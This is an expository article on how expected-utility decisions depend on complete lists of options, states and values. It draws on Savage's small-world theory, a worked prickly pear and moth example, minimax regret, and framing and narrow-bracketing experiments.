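# Missing options and missing values in expected-utility decisions

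## What an expected-utility calculation takes as given

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics, statistics and philosophy of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Under this theory, one multiplies the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses an option with the highest total. The idea grew out of seventeenth-century studies of parlour games, where the value was money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed replacing money with utility, a number for how much a result is worth to the person choosing, because an extra thousand dollars means less to a millionaire than to a poor person. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, calls expected utility the dominating approach to decisions with known probabilities.

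Before anyone can calculate expected utility, someone has to list the options, the circumstances that might affect them, and the value of each possible result. The calculation covers only the listed options, so an omitted option can't rank highest, however good it would have been.

### The table and the formula

A decision is usually laid out as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. A state is a way the world might be that affects what the options lead to and that the chooser does not control. Each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) explains the layout with an omelet. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These three options and two states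 (good egg, rotten egg) give six outcomes, the worst of which is no omelet and five good eggs wasted.

Savage grants that the table may look too simple, and he answers two complaints with repairs that work once somebody has noticed what is missing. First, somebody might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage replies that there are then four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Second, a spoiled omelet might raise the question of what to have for breakfast. In that case, the list of options was too short, and "break into bowl" should be replaced by several plans, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it turns out bad.

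With probabilities for the states and utilities for the outcomes, the expected utility of an option *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*,

where P(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome of *a* in that state. The formula supplies none of its five inputs: the options, the states, the outcomes, the probabilities and the utilities. A decision model is closed when the analyst treats its options, states and values as complete while solving it.

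The running example comes from Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or she can continue the status quo of spending everything on uprooting the plant by hand. Steele and Stefánsson's table has no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

| | Moth eats the cactus if released (P = 0.6) | Moth does not eat it if released (P = 0.4) | Expected utility |
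|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated: 100 | Cactus thriving, resources wasted: 20 | 68 |
| Status quo | Cactus thriving: 40 | Cactus thriving: 40 | 40 |

The expected utility of releasing the moth is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. The expected utility of the status quo is 40 whatever the moth would do. Releasing the moth therefore has the higher expected utility, and would at any probability above 0.25 for the outcome worth 100, since 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40. The words "if released" in the columns matter because the formula uses the same P(*s*) for every option. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that Savage therefore wanted states whose probability does not depend on what one chooses. What the moth would eat if released does not depend on whether one releases it.

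The example is based on a real case from the 1920s, when Australia released such a moth and it eradicated the cactus. Other introductions of this kind in Australia ended badly, and Steele and Stefánsson point out that their conservationist overlooked two possibilities. The moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants, and a targeted chemical or a different biological control might remove the cactus with less risk to the ecosystem. The table includes neither possibility, so neither can change the 68 or the 40.

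Changing the decision rule would not add the missing option. Maximin and minimax regret, which don't use probabilities, give different results here, but both compare only the two listed options. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the status quo (40 against 20). Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best listed option in each state, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is releasing the moth (20 against 60).

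The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write that decision theory assumes a person who faces "a predetermined choice set" and must specify the states in advance. They add that the choice can vary markedly with the list of states, even when the options, utilities and decision rule are fixed. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) writes that the theory assumes a decision maker who can list every state that could occur. He writes that these states are "known unknowns", and that the theory does not address "unconceived alternatives", the philosopher Kyle Stanford's name for possibilities that nobody has yet thought of.

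Hansson distinguishes closed sets of options, to which nobody can add, from open ones. A ballot paper closes the set for the voter. Somebody wondering how to spend the evening may close it herself by deciding that only the cinema and staying at home are worth considering. Open sets are very common in life, but theorists assume closed ones because open sets in general allow no definitive solution. Hansson reports a study that suggests how much of real decision-making this leaves out. Henry Mintzberg and two colleagues followed 25 decision processes, and in 21 of them finding and designing options outweighed both identifying the problem and selecting a solution. Hansson accepts their complaint that decision theory has dealt almost exclusively with the evaluation and choice that come at the end.

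### What the representation theorems establish

Expected utility theory rests on a family of mathematical results called representation theorems. They show that if an agent's preferences over a given set of options satisfy certain axioms, those preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility. They don't guarantee that the lists of options and values are complete.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known representation theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose a person can rank any two lotteries (ties allowed), her ranking contains no cycles, and it satisfies independence and continuity. Independence means that if she prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not reverse her preference. Continuity rules out outcomes so good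 or so bad that even the smallest chance of them would outweigh any difference in the other outcomes. Then it is possible to assign utilities to outcomes so that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

The theorem also gives the utilities a meaning. A utility of 40 for a thriving cactus means that the conservationist is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery with a one-in-four chance of eradication and a three-in-four chance of a thriving cactus and wasted resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the same construction to place a holiday in Bangkok three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Only relative positions on the scale matter, so doubling every utility in the cactus table and adding ten would turn 68 and 40 into 146 and 90 without changing the ranking. A utility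 of 68 is therefore not an amount of anything, and it doesn't show how far the best listed option falls below the best one available.

Savage's theorem assumes less at the outset, because it does not take the probabilities as known. It derives both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among options. For Savage, an option is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, and the person must have preferences over far more of these functions than she could ever carry out. The cactus table has two states and three distinct outcomes, which makes nine functions, and the conservationist can perform two. (The table is a simplified illustration, since the full theorem needs infinitely many states.) One of the other seven gives her an eradicated cactus whatever the moth would eat. Savage requires a function like this, with the same outcome in every state, for every outcome.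 Thoma illustrates how odd such functions can be with an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow, and reports that Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected to the theory on this ground in 1965.

The long list of functions is not a complete list of options. Suppose a chemical spray would certainly eradicate the cactus, with no side effects. The function that matches it is already among the nine and ranks highest, with a utility of 100, but nothing marks it as something the conservationist could do. If the spray also left a residue in the soil, none of the nine functions would describe it, because that outcome is not in the table.

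Savage limits his claim about what a maximiser achieves to the set F of available options. He proves that if F is finite, it contains at least one option to which the person prefers no other option *in F*. No condition on preferences settles whether somebody has put every available option into F, which is a question of fact.

The theorems establish a link, over a stated domain, between consistent preferences and a set of probabilities and utilities. Manski stresses that preferences meet the axioms if and only if one can represent them as maximising expected utility. Savage mainly used his axioms to check his own decisions for consistency, and they are good for that. But Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observes that a roulette player who feels lucky may bet in full accordance with the axioms even though her probabilities differ from those of the wheel. Similarly,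 a conservationist can satisfy every axiom without ever having heard of chemical weed control.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage knew that tables like his were parts of something larger. He contrasted "Look before you leap", as advice to decide now on a plan for every contingency, with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", as advice to leave later problems for later. Taken to its extreme, the first proverb would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of her life, in its smallest details, against every possible state of the world. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, and even a picnic or a game of chess is too much to plan this way.

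Savage's compromise was to look before leaping within a problem small enough to allow it. This simplified problem is a small world, and the full problem it comes from, which includes everything relevant to the person, is the grand world. Savage wrote that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds". He thought the selection was a matter of judgement and experience, and took some comfort from the considerable agreement that people reach in practice. *Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* (Gyntelberg and Hansen, 2004) quotes a later passage of his book, in which he admits that any claim to realism rests on the idea that some of these small decisions reproduce the workings of the grand one.

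A small world, in Savage's sense, groups the states of a larger world by ignoring some distinctions between them, but it still covers every state. Savage distinguishes this from ignoring states outright, which he allows for states the person regards as virtually impossible. For example, a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, have 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg can use just two states, each covering 2,048 of the original ones.

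According to Thoma, the philosopher James Joyce holds that a person may rationally use a small world to the extent that she has good reason to believe the grand world would give the same solution. Joyce thinks this condition is easier to meet in Richard Jeffrey's rival to Savage's theory, where an option's value is the same however finely one divides up the possibilities. That holds only if the person values the coarse outcomes correctly. The conservationist would have to give "cactus eradicated" a number that already allows for the chance of ruined native plants, which she can hardly do if she has never thought of that possibility. Savage worked out a test of whether a small world agrees with a finer one, but somebody must first describe the finer one. Thoma adds that, because deliberation takes time and effort, a person might sensibly settle for a small world even when she is fairly sure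 that the grand world would give a different answer, provided the two answers are close enough.

The economist Ken Binmore takes the stricter view that Savage's theory applies only in small worlds, where a person can examine in advance the implications of everything she might later learn. His *Making decisions in large worlds* uses Savage's own terms to say that in a large world there are some bridges one cannot cross before coming to them. Binmore thinks people reach consistent probabilities by revising their gut feelings. A person asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of events, finds that her answers clash, and adjusts them until they fit. Savage did something similar in Paris, when he revised his answers to a puzzle of Maurice Allais's after learning that they were inconsistent. The axioms hold only after this "massaging" is complete, and nobody can complete it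 for events that she cannot foresee.

Binmore applies Savage's phrase "utterly ridiculous" to any use of the theory outside small worlds, which stretches the text, since Savage was describing the attempt to plan a whole life. Savage also says that taking the larger of two worlds as one's model does no harm in principle. This makes little practical difference, because both men agree that nobody can work through the largest world. Binmore also argues that people seldom know the correct set of states even in small worlds, a point that doesn't depend on how one reads Savage. He makes an exception for games, which are small worlds almost by definition. The rules of chess, for example, fix the legal moves, while no such rules exist for weed control.

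### Kinds of incompleteness

The cactus table is short in several ways, which call for different repairs.

The table is missing an option, such as the targeted chemical. It is also missing a state, though this is less obvious because its two columns, one where the moth would eat the cactus and one where it would not, cover every case. Each column combines worlds in which the moth attacks native plants with worlds in which it leaves them alone, and these need separate columns. In other models a whole column is absent, as when a farmer plans for drought and normal rain but forgets about floods.

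An option can also be described too coarsely. "Release the moth" might mean releasing it everywhere at once or trying it first on an isolated site. These have different prospects, so one row of numbers cannot be right for both. Savage's "break into bowl" was also too coarse until he split it into plans.

Finally, the table may lack an attribute, meaning a feature of outcomes that the decision maker cares about. Suppose the conservationist values native plants but wrote down utilities that score only the cactus and the resources spent on it. Adding columns for what else the moth eats would not help, because an eradicated cactus would still score 100 in each of them. Utilities that include native plants are also of little use if the table has no column in which those plants are harmed. Thoma, again drawing on Joyce, says that a person has not fully described an outcome if she would strictly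 prefer it with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Thoma's table about spending a year on a boat records only whether the boat is seaworthy. She calls it "hopelessly underspecified", since she would also care how much money she had.

A modeller may leave something out on purpose, to keep the problem manageable. Unawareness, which Steele and Stefánsson call limited awareness, is a harder case. They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her situation without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect were unaware of it in this sense, and so is someone who momentarily forgets to consider her health when choosing a career. An omission need not lead to a bad choice. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people responsible did not consider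 the climate. Steele and Stefánsson judge that the decision was arguably still right, though it was made without one of the best reasons for it.

Hansson gives a broader classification in *Uncertainty and Control*. He writes that decision theory has traditionally dealt with problems whose options and potential outcomes are known, while real decisions usually begin in a much less orderly state. He calls that state great uncertainty and divides it into four components. Uncertainty of demarcation means that the options are not settled, which covers both the missing chemical and the vague "release the moth". Uncertainty of consequences means that some option may have effects nobody has identified, which covers a missing state. Uncertainty of values means that the chooser has not determined the relevant values precisely enough. A missing attribute fits this only loosely, because a utility function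 can be precise about the cactus and still omit the native plants. Uncertainty of reliance concerns whether to trust information from others, such as experts. It matches no single gap in the table, but it can contribute to any of them. For example, if an entomologist assures the conservationist that the moth eats only prickly pear, she will see no need for another column.

All of this is separate from what decision theorists call incomplete preferences. A person has incomplete preferences when she can neither rank one of two options above the other nor call them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people in the world who can read with two more people who live to sixty. She lacks a judgement about items on the list, though the list itself is complete, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires her to have one. Most decision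 theorists follow Jeffrey in asking only that she could fill in the ranking without breaking the other axioms.

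## How omissions from the model change the recommended choice

Releasing the moth has an expected utility of 68, against 40 for the status quo, so the conservationist would release it if she knew of no other option. Suppose somebody tells her about a targeted chemical that kills most of the prickly pear and harms little else. She gives that outcome a utility of 75, whatever the moth would have eaten, so spraying has an expected utility of 75 and she should spray instead.

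Varying the uncertain probability (sensitivity analysis) would not have revealed the mistake. The moth's expected utility is 20 + 80*p*, where *p* is the probability that it eats the cactus. The moth beats the status quo when *p* exceeds 0.25, but the chemical beats the moth when *p* is below 0.6875. For any *p* between those values, the moth remains the best option in the table even though the chemical, which the table omits, is better.

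Savage treats the highest expected utility in a set of options as the value of the whole set. The conservationist's set is worth 68 without the chemical and 75 with it. Without the chemical, raising the moth's chance of success from 60 to 68.75 per cent would also bring the set's value to 75. If probabilities and utilities are fixed, adding options never lowers a set's value, and raises it only if the best new option has a higher expected utility than the best old one. Leaving out a chemical with an expected utility of 60, for example, would not change the value of her set.

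A new option can also be combined with an old one. Suppose she can release the moth first and spray only if it fails, and that spraying late has a utility of 60. This plan has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, more than either method alone. If she adds only a row for the chemical, she still misses the best plan.

### A missing state

Omitting a state can put the listed options in the wrong order, which omitting an option cannot do. Suppose the moth, if released, has a 0.2 probability of becoming a pest itself, with a utility of −200. Scaling the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 proportionally so that they sum to the remaining 0.8 gives 0.48 and 0.32.

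| | Moth eats only the cactus (P = 0.48) | Moth does not eat the cactus (P = 0.32) | Moth becomes a pest (P = 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | 100 | 20 | −200 | 14.4 |
| Status quo | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Targeted chemical | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The expected utility of releasing the moth falls from 68 to 14.4, well below that of the status quo. This ranking does not depend on scaling the existing probabilities proportionally to make room for the new state. Taking the whole 0.2 from the first column would lower the expected utility of release to 8, and taking it from the second would lower it to 24.

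A less likely pest state could also change the recommended choice. If its probability is *q*, the moth's expected utility is 68(1 − *q*) − 200*q*, which equals 40 when *q* is 28/268, or about 0.104. Above that value, the status quo is better. The threshold falls as the missing outcome gets worse, from about 0.24 for a utility of −50 to about 0.026 for −1,000.

Many omitted states make no difference to the choice. If a new state has the same utility under both options, adding it shrinks the moth's lead of 28 without reversing it. An omitted state can also favour the new option, such as one in which the cactus spreads faster than anyone can uproot it. People who suspect that a new option has outcomes they have not listed may still prefer what they already do. *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (Drechsler, 2012) derives such a bias from two assumptions: that people dislike not knowing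 which outcome an option has in a given state, and that the status quo is free of this uncertainty. The second assumption is doubtful for the cactus, since uprooting by hand may have unlisted outcomes too.

In an example from Savage, a manufacturer of paper napkins has to decide how much to spend on checking their quality. He complains that he cannot write down his payoffs because he doesn't know how the public will react to better or worse napkins. Savage answers that the manufacturer has described the state of his product but forgotten the state of the public. Once he includes both in the model, he can write the payoffs down. But if he cannot observe the state of the public, applying the minimax rule rigorously will lead him to leave the napkin business. Rules that ignore probabilities are very sensitive to an added state. In the cactus table, minimax regret favoured the moth over the status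 quo until the pest state was added. It now favours the status quo, however unlikely the pest is.

### When a new option changes the order of the old ones

Adding the chemical as an option did not change how the moth ranked against the status quo. No new option could have changed this while the probabilities and utilities stayed fixed, because an option's expected utility depends only on the utilities of its own outcomes and the probabilities of the states.

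Regret differs because it measures each option against the best one in each state. The example below gives payoffs for options A and B in two states, and then adds option C.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

Without option C, the best payoffs in the two states are 10 and 4. Option A falls short of these by at most 4 and option B by at most 6, so minimax regret selects A. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 to 12. A then falls short by 12 in that state and B by 8, so minimax regret selects B instead, even though C itself is not chosen.

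An expected-utility maximiser prefers A to B whenever the probability of state 1 exceeds 0.4, with or without C. Once C is available, she would never choose B at all. B beats A only if state 1 has a probability below 0.4, and beats C only if it has a probability above two thirds. A coin toss between A and C would also give her an average of 5 in state 1 and 6 in state 2, better than B in both. (If the chooser may randomise, minimax regret does not select B here either. Savage shows that reversals of this kind can still occur with randomising, but they need different payoffs.)

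The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to the rule on these grounds. Savage illustrates the objection with a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have a duck instead of a chicken. Savage agrees that this would be absurd if the rule were supposed to identify the best option. But he says he knows of nobody who claims that it does, and that people use it as a rule of thumb when they cannot say what "best" means. The same change of choice is natural in a group, where a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available.

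An expected-utility maximiser can leave out options she would reject without changing her choice, but someone who minimises regret may choose differently if she leaves out an option she would have rejected anyway.

People often learn something else when they learn of a new option. Suppose the conservationist hears of the chemical from a neighbour who bought it after the same moth had failed on similar land. She lowers the probability that the moth will eat her cactus from 0.6 to 0.2, which reduces the moth's expected utility to 36, below the status quo. The order of the old options has changed because of what she learned about the moth. If the chemical turned out to be unavailable in her region, she would still have reason to prefer the status quo. Under minimax regret, by contrast, removing C again would restore the choice of A.

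A new option can also change the utilities of old outcomes. Savage remarks that a prize is strictly an opportunity to choose among further options. A cash prize, for example, lets the winner choose what to buy. Similarly, if the conservationist could use the chemical next year, a thriving cactus now would be a smaller loss. Suppose the utility of a thriving cactus rises from 40 to 90, and that of a thriving cactus with wasted resources rises from 20 to 70. The status quo then has a utility of 90, and releasing the moth has an expected utility of 88. She should therefore wait, although in the original table the expected utility of releasing the moth was 28 higher than that of the status quo.

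### Descriptions that are too coarse

Suppose the conservationist could first try the moth on an isolated site. The trial lowers her final utility by 5, confines any damage to the site, and shows which of the three states in the larger table is true. If the moth eats only the cactus, she releases it everywhere and ends with 95. Otherwise she uproots the cactus and ends with 35. The trial has an expected utility of 0.48 × 95 + 0.52 × 35 = 63.8. If her table omitted both the trial and the chemical, she would reject the moth, because releasing it everywhere has an expected utility of only 14.4, and choose uprooting, which is worth 40.

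Describing outcomes too coarsely causes a subtler problem, because it can hide uncertainty. Savage imagines a man named Jones who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. A small-world model treats these as three certain outcomes, but they are uncertain options in a larger model that includes other events in Jones's life. How much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and he would want no car at all if illness in the family were about to drain his savings.

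This led Savage to set two conditions for a small world to be good enough. The utility of each coarse outcome must equal its expected utility in the grand world, and each event must have the same probability in both worlds. He called a small world that meets both conditions a microcosm. He used "pseudo-microcosm" for one that obeys his axioms but may not meet these conditions.

The utility condition turned out to hold automatically for any small world that obeys the axioms, which Savage found somewhat surprising. The probability condition does not. There are two ways to find the probability of a coarse state, as Drechsler explains. One can add up the probabilities of the finer states within it, or one can infer it from the person's preferences among the coarse options. The results may differ, because a person who would rather win a prize in one state than in another may think that state more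 likely, or may simply value the prize more there. For a prize that is always better than the alternative, the probability inferred from her preferences is

Q(*B*) = P(*B*) × (average gain from the prize in *B*) / (average gain from the prize overall),

where P(*B*) is the probability of event *B* in the finer model.

Suppose next year is equally likely to be wet or dry. On a new scale, a thriving cactus is worth 0. Clearing it completely is worth 150 in a wet year, when good pasture replaces it, and 50 in a dry year. Partial clearance is worth a proportional share of these values. A coarse model treats "cactus cleared" as a single outcome worth the average, 100. Plan X clears everything in a wet year and nothing in a dry year. Plan Y clears 60 per cent in either year.

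| | Wet year (P = 0.5) | Dry year (P = 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X, finer model | 150 | 0 | 75 |
| Plan Y, finer model | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Plan X, coarse model | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Plan Y, coarse model | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The coarse model recommends Y and the finer model recommends X, even though the weather probabilities are accurate and every coarse utility is a correct average. An analyst who used the coarse model to infer the probability of a wet year from the decision-maker's preferences would get 0.5 × 150/100 = 0.75. Using 0.75 in the coarse model produces the correct values of 75 for X and 60 for Y. But she thinks the probability of a wet year is 0.5, and she would lose money if she used 0.75 to bet on the weather.

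Savage's own example has the same structure. The states of his larger world are the points of a square, all equally likely, and the small world groups them into vertical lines. Every prize is a multiple of a single prize whose value varies across the square. The probabilities in the two worlds agree only if that prize has the same average value on every line.

In other cases Savage was confident that they agree. The numbers drawn in a lottery affect an ordinary person's life only through the prizes, so a car is worth the same to her whichever ticket wins it. But he could not give a general test, and he conceded that his condition seemed "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought the risk of being misled was remote but called the lack of a usable criterion a ground for caution.

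The statistician Glenn Shafer considered this a reason to revise the theory. According to Drechsler, Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and pointed out that nobody can verify whether small-world probabilities agree with it. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Shafer argues that people construct their small worlds, probabilities and preferences while thinking about a decision. On his account, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. This fits Savage's own examples, since the lottery is where he felt sure of his probabilities. In a later version, also called *Savage Revisited* (1988), Shafer adds that treating expected utility as the only rational standard now obstructs work on other tools for judging probability and value.

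Part of Shafer's case is that people often violate Savage's axioms. A common reply is that a standard of rationality can be valid even if people often violate it, just as logic is valid even though people reason badly. Savage himself reported that when he noticed his preferences were circular, he felt much as he did when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he easily reversed one of those preferences. Shafer answers that Savage's argument for the standard relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

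Drechsler agrees that the grand world is hard to make sense of, but keeps expected utility as the right standard wherever a person can build a small world, and looks for separate principles where they can't. This frees the theory from depending on an infinitely detailed model, but doesn't help people tell whether the small world they have built is a good one. Comparing it with a finer model, as in the example of the wet and dry years, can expose a fault in the small world but can't show that the finer model has none.

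### One decision, many tables

A person's preferences also do not determine which table she is using. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) shows that any nontrivial decision problem has many representations of Savage's kind, with different states and outcomes. In the example of the wet and dry years, someone who prefers X to Y may assign rain a probability of 0.5 and value clearance differently in the two years, or she may assign it a probability of 0.75 and value clearance equally in both.

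Blume and colleagues start from the way people describe their choices. Their options are instructions such as "if the noon price is below $600, buy 100 shares, otherwise buy none", whose conditions are statements the person can understand and test. They derive the states and outcomes, as well as the probabilities and utilities, from the person's preferences among such instructions when those preferences satisfy certain axioms. The person may treat two descriptions of one event as different events if she has not noticed that they are equivalent.

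They also report a 2016 result of Grabiszewski's that it takes little to count as an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose a person can rank all the options in a finite table without cycles, and her ranking meets a monotonicity condition (roughly, better outcomes never make an option worse). Even if her preferences violate expected utility in that table, there is another table, with its own states and outcomes, in which the same preferences maximise expected utility.

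An analyst can therefore mistake his own omission for an error by the person he is studying. If he has only the original two columns and sees the conservationist keep uprooting cactus, he will conclude that she has passed up 28 units of expected utility. But if she has the pest column in mind, she has avoided a loss of 25.6 units. Blume and colleagues warn against letting rationality mean "agreement with the experimenter's view of the world". A good fit also doesn't show that the analyst's table is complete, since her choices may fit it perfectly even if both of them have overlooked the chemical.

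### Whether choosing from a short list is irrational

If the conservationist has never heard of the chemical and releases the moth, whether she chooses irrationally depends partly on what counts as an option. Under Savage's theory, she should take the best option in the available set. She does so if the set contains only what she has thought of, but not if it contains everything she could really do, because she would prefer the chemical.

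In *Options and the Subjective Ought* (2012), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a person's options are the decisions she is able to make. He is concerned with what someone ought to do given her own beliefs and desires. In this sense, two people with the same beliefs and desires ought to do the same thing, so they must have the same options. Physical actions don't meet this requirement, because two such people may be able to perform different ones. Suppose two conservationists have the same beliefs and desires, but one's moths have died overnight in their crate without her knowing. Only the other can release her moths, but both can decide to release their moths.

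Justis Koon, in *Options Must Be External* (2020), replies that the ability to decide can also depend on facts outside a person's mind. He uses cases modelled on those of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a hidden device would prevent somebody from making a particular decision if they were about to make it. A person with such a device and a person without one may have identical beliefs and desires, yet only the person without it is able to make that decision. Hedden requires that people be able to carry out their options and that options depend only on mental states. Koon argues that, because such devices are always possible, the two requirements together would leave nobody with any options. He gives up the second requirement.

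On Hedden's view, a conservationist who does not know that such a chemical exists cannot decide to use it, so it is not an option for her, and releasing the moth may be the rational choice. The case is less clear if she knows about weedkillers but forgot them, since she arguably could have decided to spray. On Koon's view, facts outside her mind help determine her options. If she could have ordered the chemical from a supplier and used it, it can count as an option even though she never thought of it, in which case releasing the moth was not her best option.

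Koon's argument concerns hidden obstacles to a decision, so it does not settle the case of the unknown chemical. Somebody can accept the argument and still deny that a person is able to use a chemical she has never heard of. Even if the chemical was an option, concluding that she was irrational requires the further claim that a rational person picks the best of her options even when she had no way of knowing about it. Drechsler assumes that the people in her models know their description of the problem may be incomplete. She writes that without this assumption, it is unclear what we can say about their reasoning using a theory of rational choice.

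On Hedden's view, somebody who has thought of only one option cannot choose the wrong one, but she can still be at fault for not deciding to think for another hour or call an expert when she could have. Binmore, following the economist Herbert Simon, says that a person whose world is too large to examine completely must decide how to use her limited capacity to think, and that nobody yet has a formal model of how to do this. He expects her to explore more likely events more deeply, and says she would be foolish not to think again when something happens whose implications she had not explored.

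## How framing shortens the list of options and goals people consider

The conservationist began by asking whether to release a moth. If she had asked how to clear the land of cactus without harming anything else, she might have looked into chemicals at the start, and she would have considered native plants when she wrote down her utilities. Psychologists call this first step framing. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, define a decision frame as the chooser's conception of the options, outcomes and contingencies (roughly what Savage calls states) in a choice. The frame depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on the chooser's norms and habits.

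On one account, a person first frames a choice and then evaluates the options within that frame. The frame determines which question she is answering, what counts as a gain or a loss, which options she compares and how she groups the possibilities. Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, suggests that decision theorists may have worked in the wrong order by perfecting the evaluation first. He reports that Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, said he wanted to "duck" the problem of explaining how people arrive at the structure of a decision.

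### Gains, losses and the reference point

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, 152 students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the results given as deaths. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Seventy-eight per cent chose D, although C is the same program as A and D is the same as B.

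Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people actually evaluate risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. If the reference point is 600 deaths, saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. If the reference point is no deaths, losing 600 people feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they prefer a two-thirds chance of losing 600 to losing 400 for certain.

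Both versions include every option and outcome, so the experiment matters here for what it shows about utilities. An analyst who asks a health minister to rate numbers of lives saved may get different utilities from one who asks about lives lost, and a reader of the finished table couldn't tell which question the analyst asked.

A frame also determines which consequences a person counts as part of the decision. Tversky and Kahneman asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theatre to buy a $10 ticket and finding they had lost a $10 bill. Of these, 88 per cent said they would still buy the ticket. Another 200 people imagined that they had already bought the ticket and lost it, and only 46 per cent said they would buy a second one. Both groups were $10 poorer and had no ticket. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people charge the lost ticket, but not the lost bill, to a mental account for the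 play, which then seems to cost $20. They think people more often count only the direct consequences of the option they are considering. This saves effort, but it can be a mistake when two decisions affect the same total.

### Deciding linked questions separately

Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions and told them to look at both before answering. The first was between A, a certain gain of $240, and B, a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between C, a certain loss of $750, and D, a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people chose A (84 per cent) and D (87 per cent), as prospect theory predicts. Because the results add up, they were really choosing among four combinations. If the two gambles are independent, these are:

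| Combination | Possible results | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Lose $510 for certain | −$510 |
| A and D | 25% chance of winning $240, 75% chance of losing $760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25% chance of winning $250, 75% chance of losing $750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 6.25% chance of winning $1,000, 37.5% chance of breaking even, 56.25% chance of losing $1,000 | −$500 |

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D, with $10 more in either case, so decision theorists say that B and C dominate A and D. Yet 73 per cent of people chose A and D, and only 3 per cent chose B and C. When another 86 people saw the two combinations with the sums already done, all of them chose B and C. The first group had solved two models with two options each, and neither model included the best pair as an option.

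Many people still chose A and D when real money was at stake. Tversky and Kahneman repeated the problem with 126 people, dividing the amounts by 50 and letting one participant in ten play for real money. Sixty per cent chose A and D, and 6 per cent chose B and C. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, ran a stricter test in London with sums of up to £10, in which both decisions affected every participant's pay. Of 53 participants, 28 per cent chose A and D, a smaller share than in the original study. Another 45 were shown all four combinations and chose among them directly, and none chose A and D.

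Rabin and Weizsäcker also put the problem to a representative sample of Americans, with hypothetical sums in the hundreds of dollars. Of those who saw two separate decisions, 66 per cent chose A and D, compared with 6 per cent of those who saw the four combinations. In a second problem, about half of respondents chose the dominated pair when the decisions were separate, and 29 per cent still did so when they saw the combinations. Separate evaluation therefore can't be the only source of dominated choices, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for the 29 per cent.

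Someone who maximises expected utility can make the same mistake. Suppose a woman has 100 units of wealth, and her utility is the square root of her final wealth. She must first choose between losing 70 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of losing 100. The certain loss leaves her with 30, which has a utility of about 5.5. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she accepts the certain loss. She must also choose between gaining 45 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of gaining 100. If she again starts her calculation from 100, the certain gain has a utility of about 12.04 and the gamble about 12.07, so she gambles.

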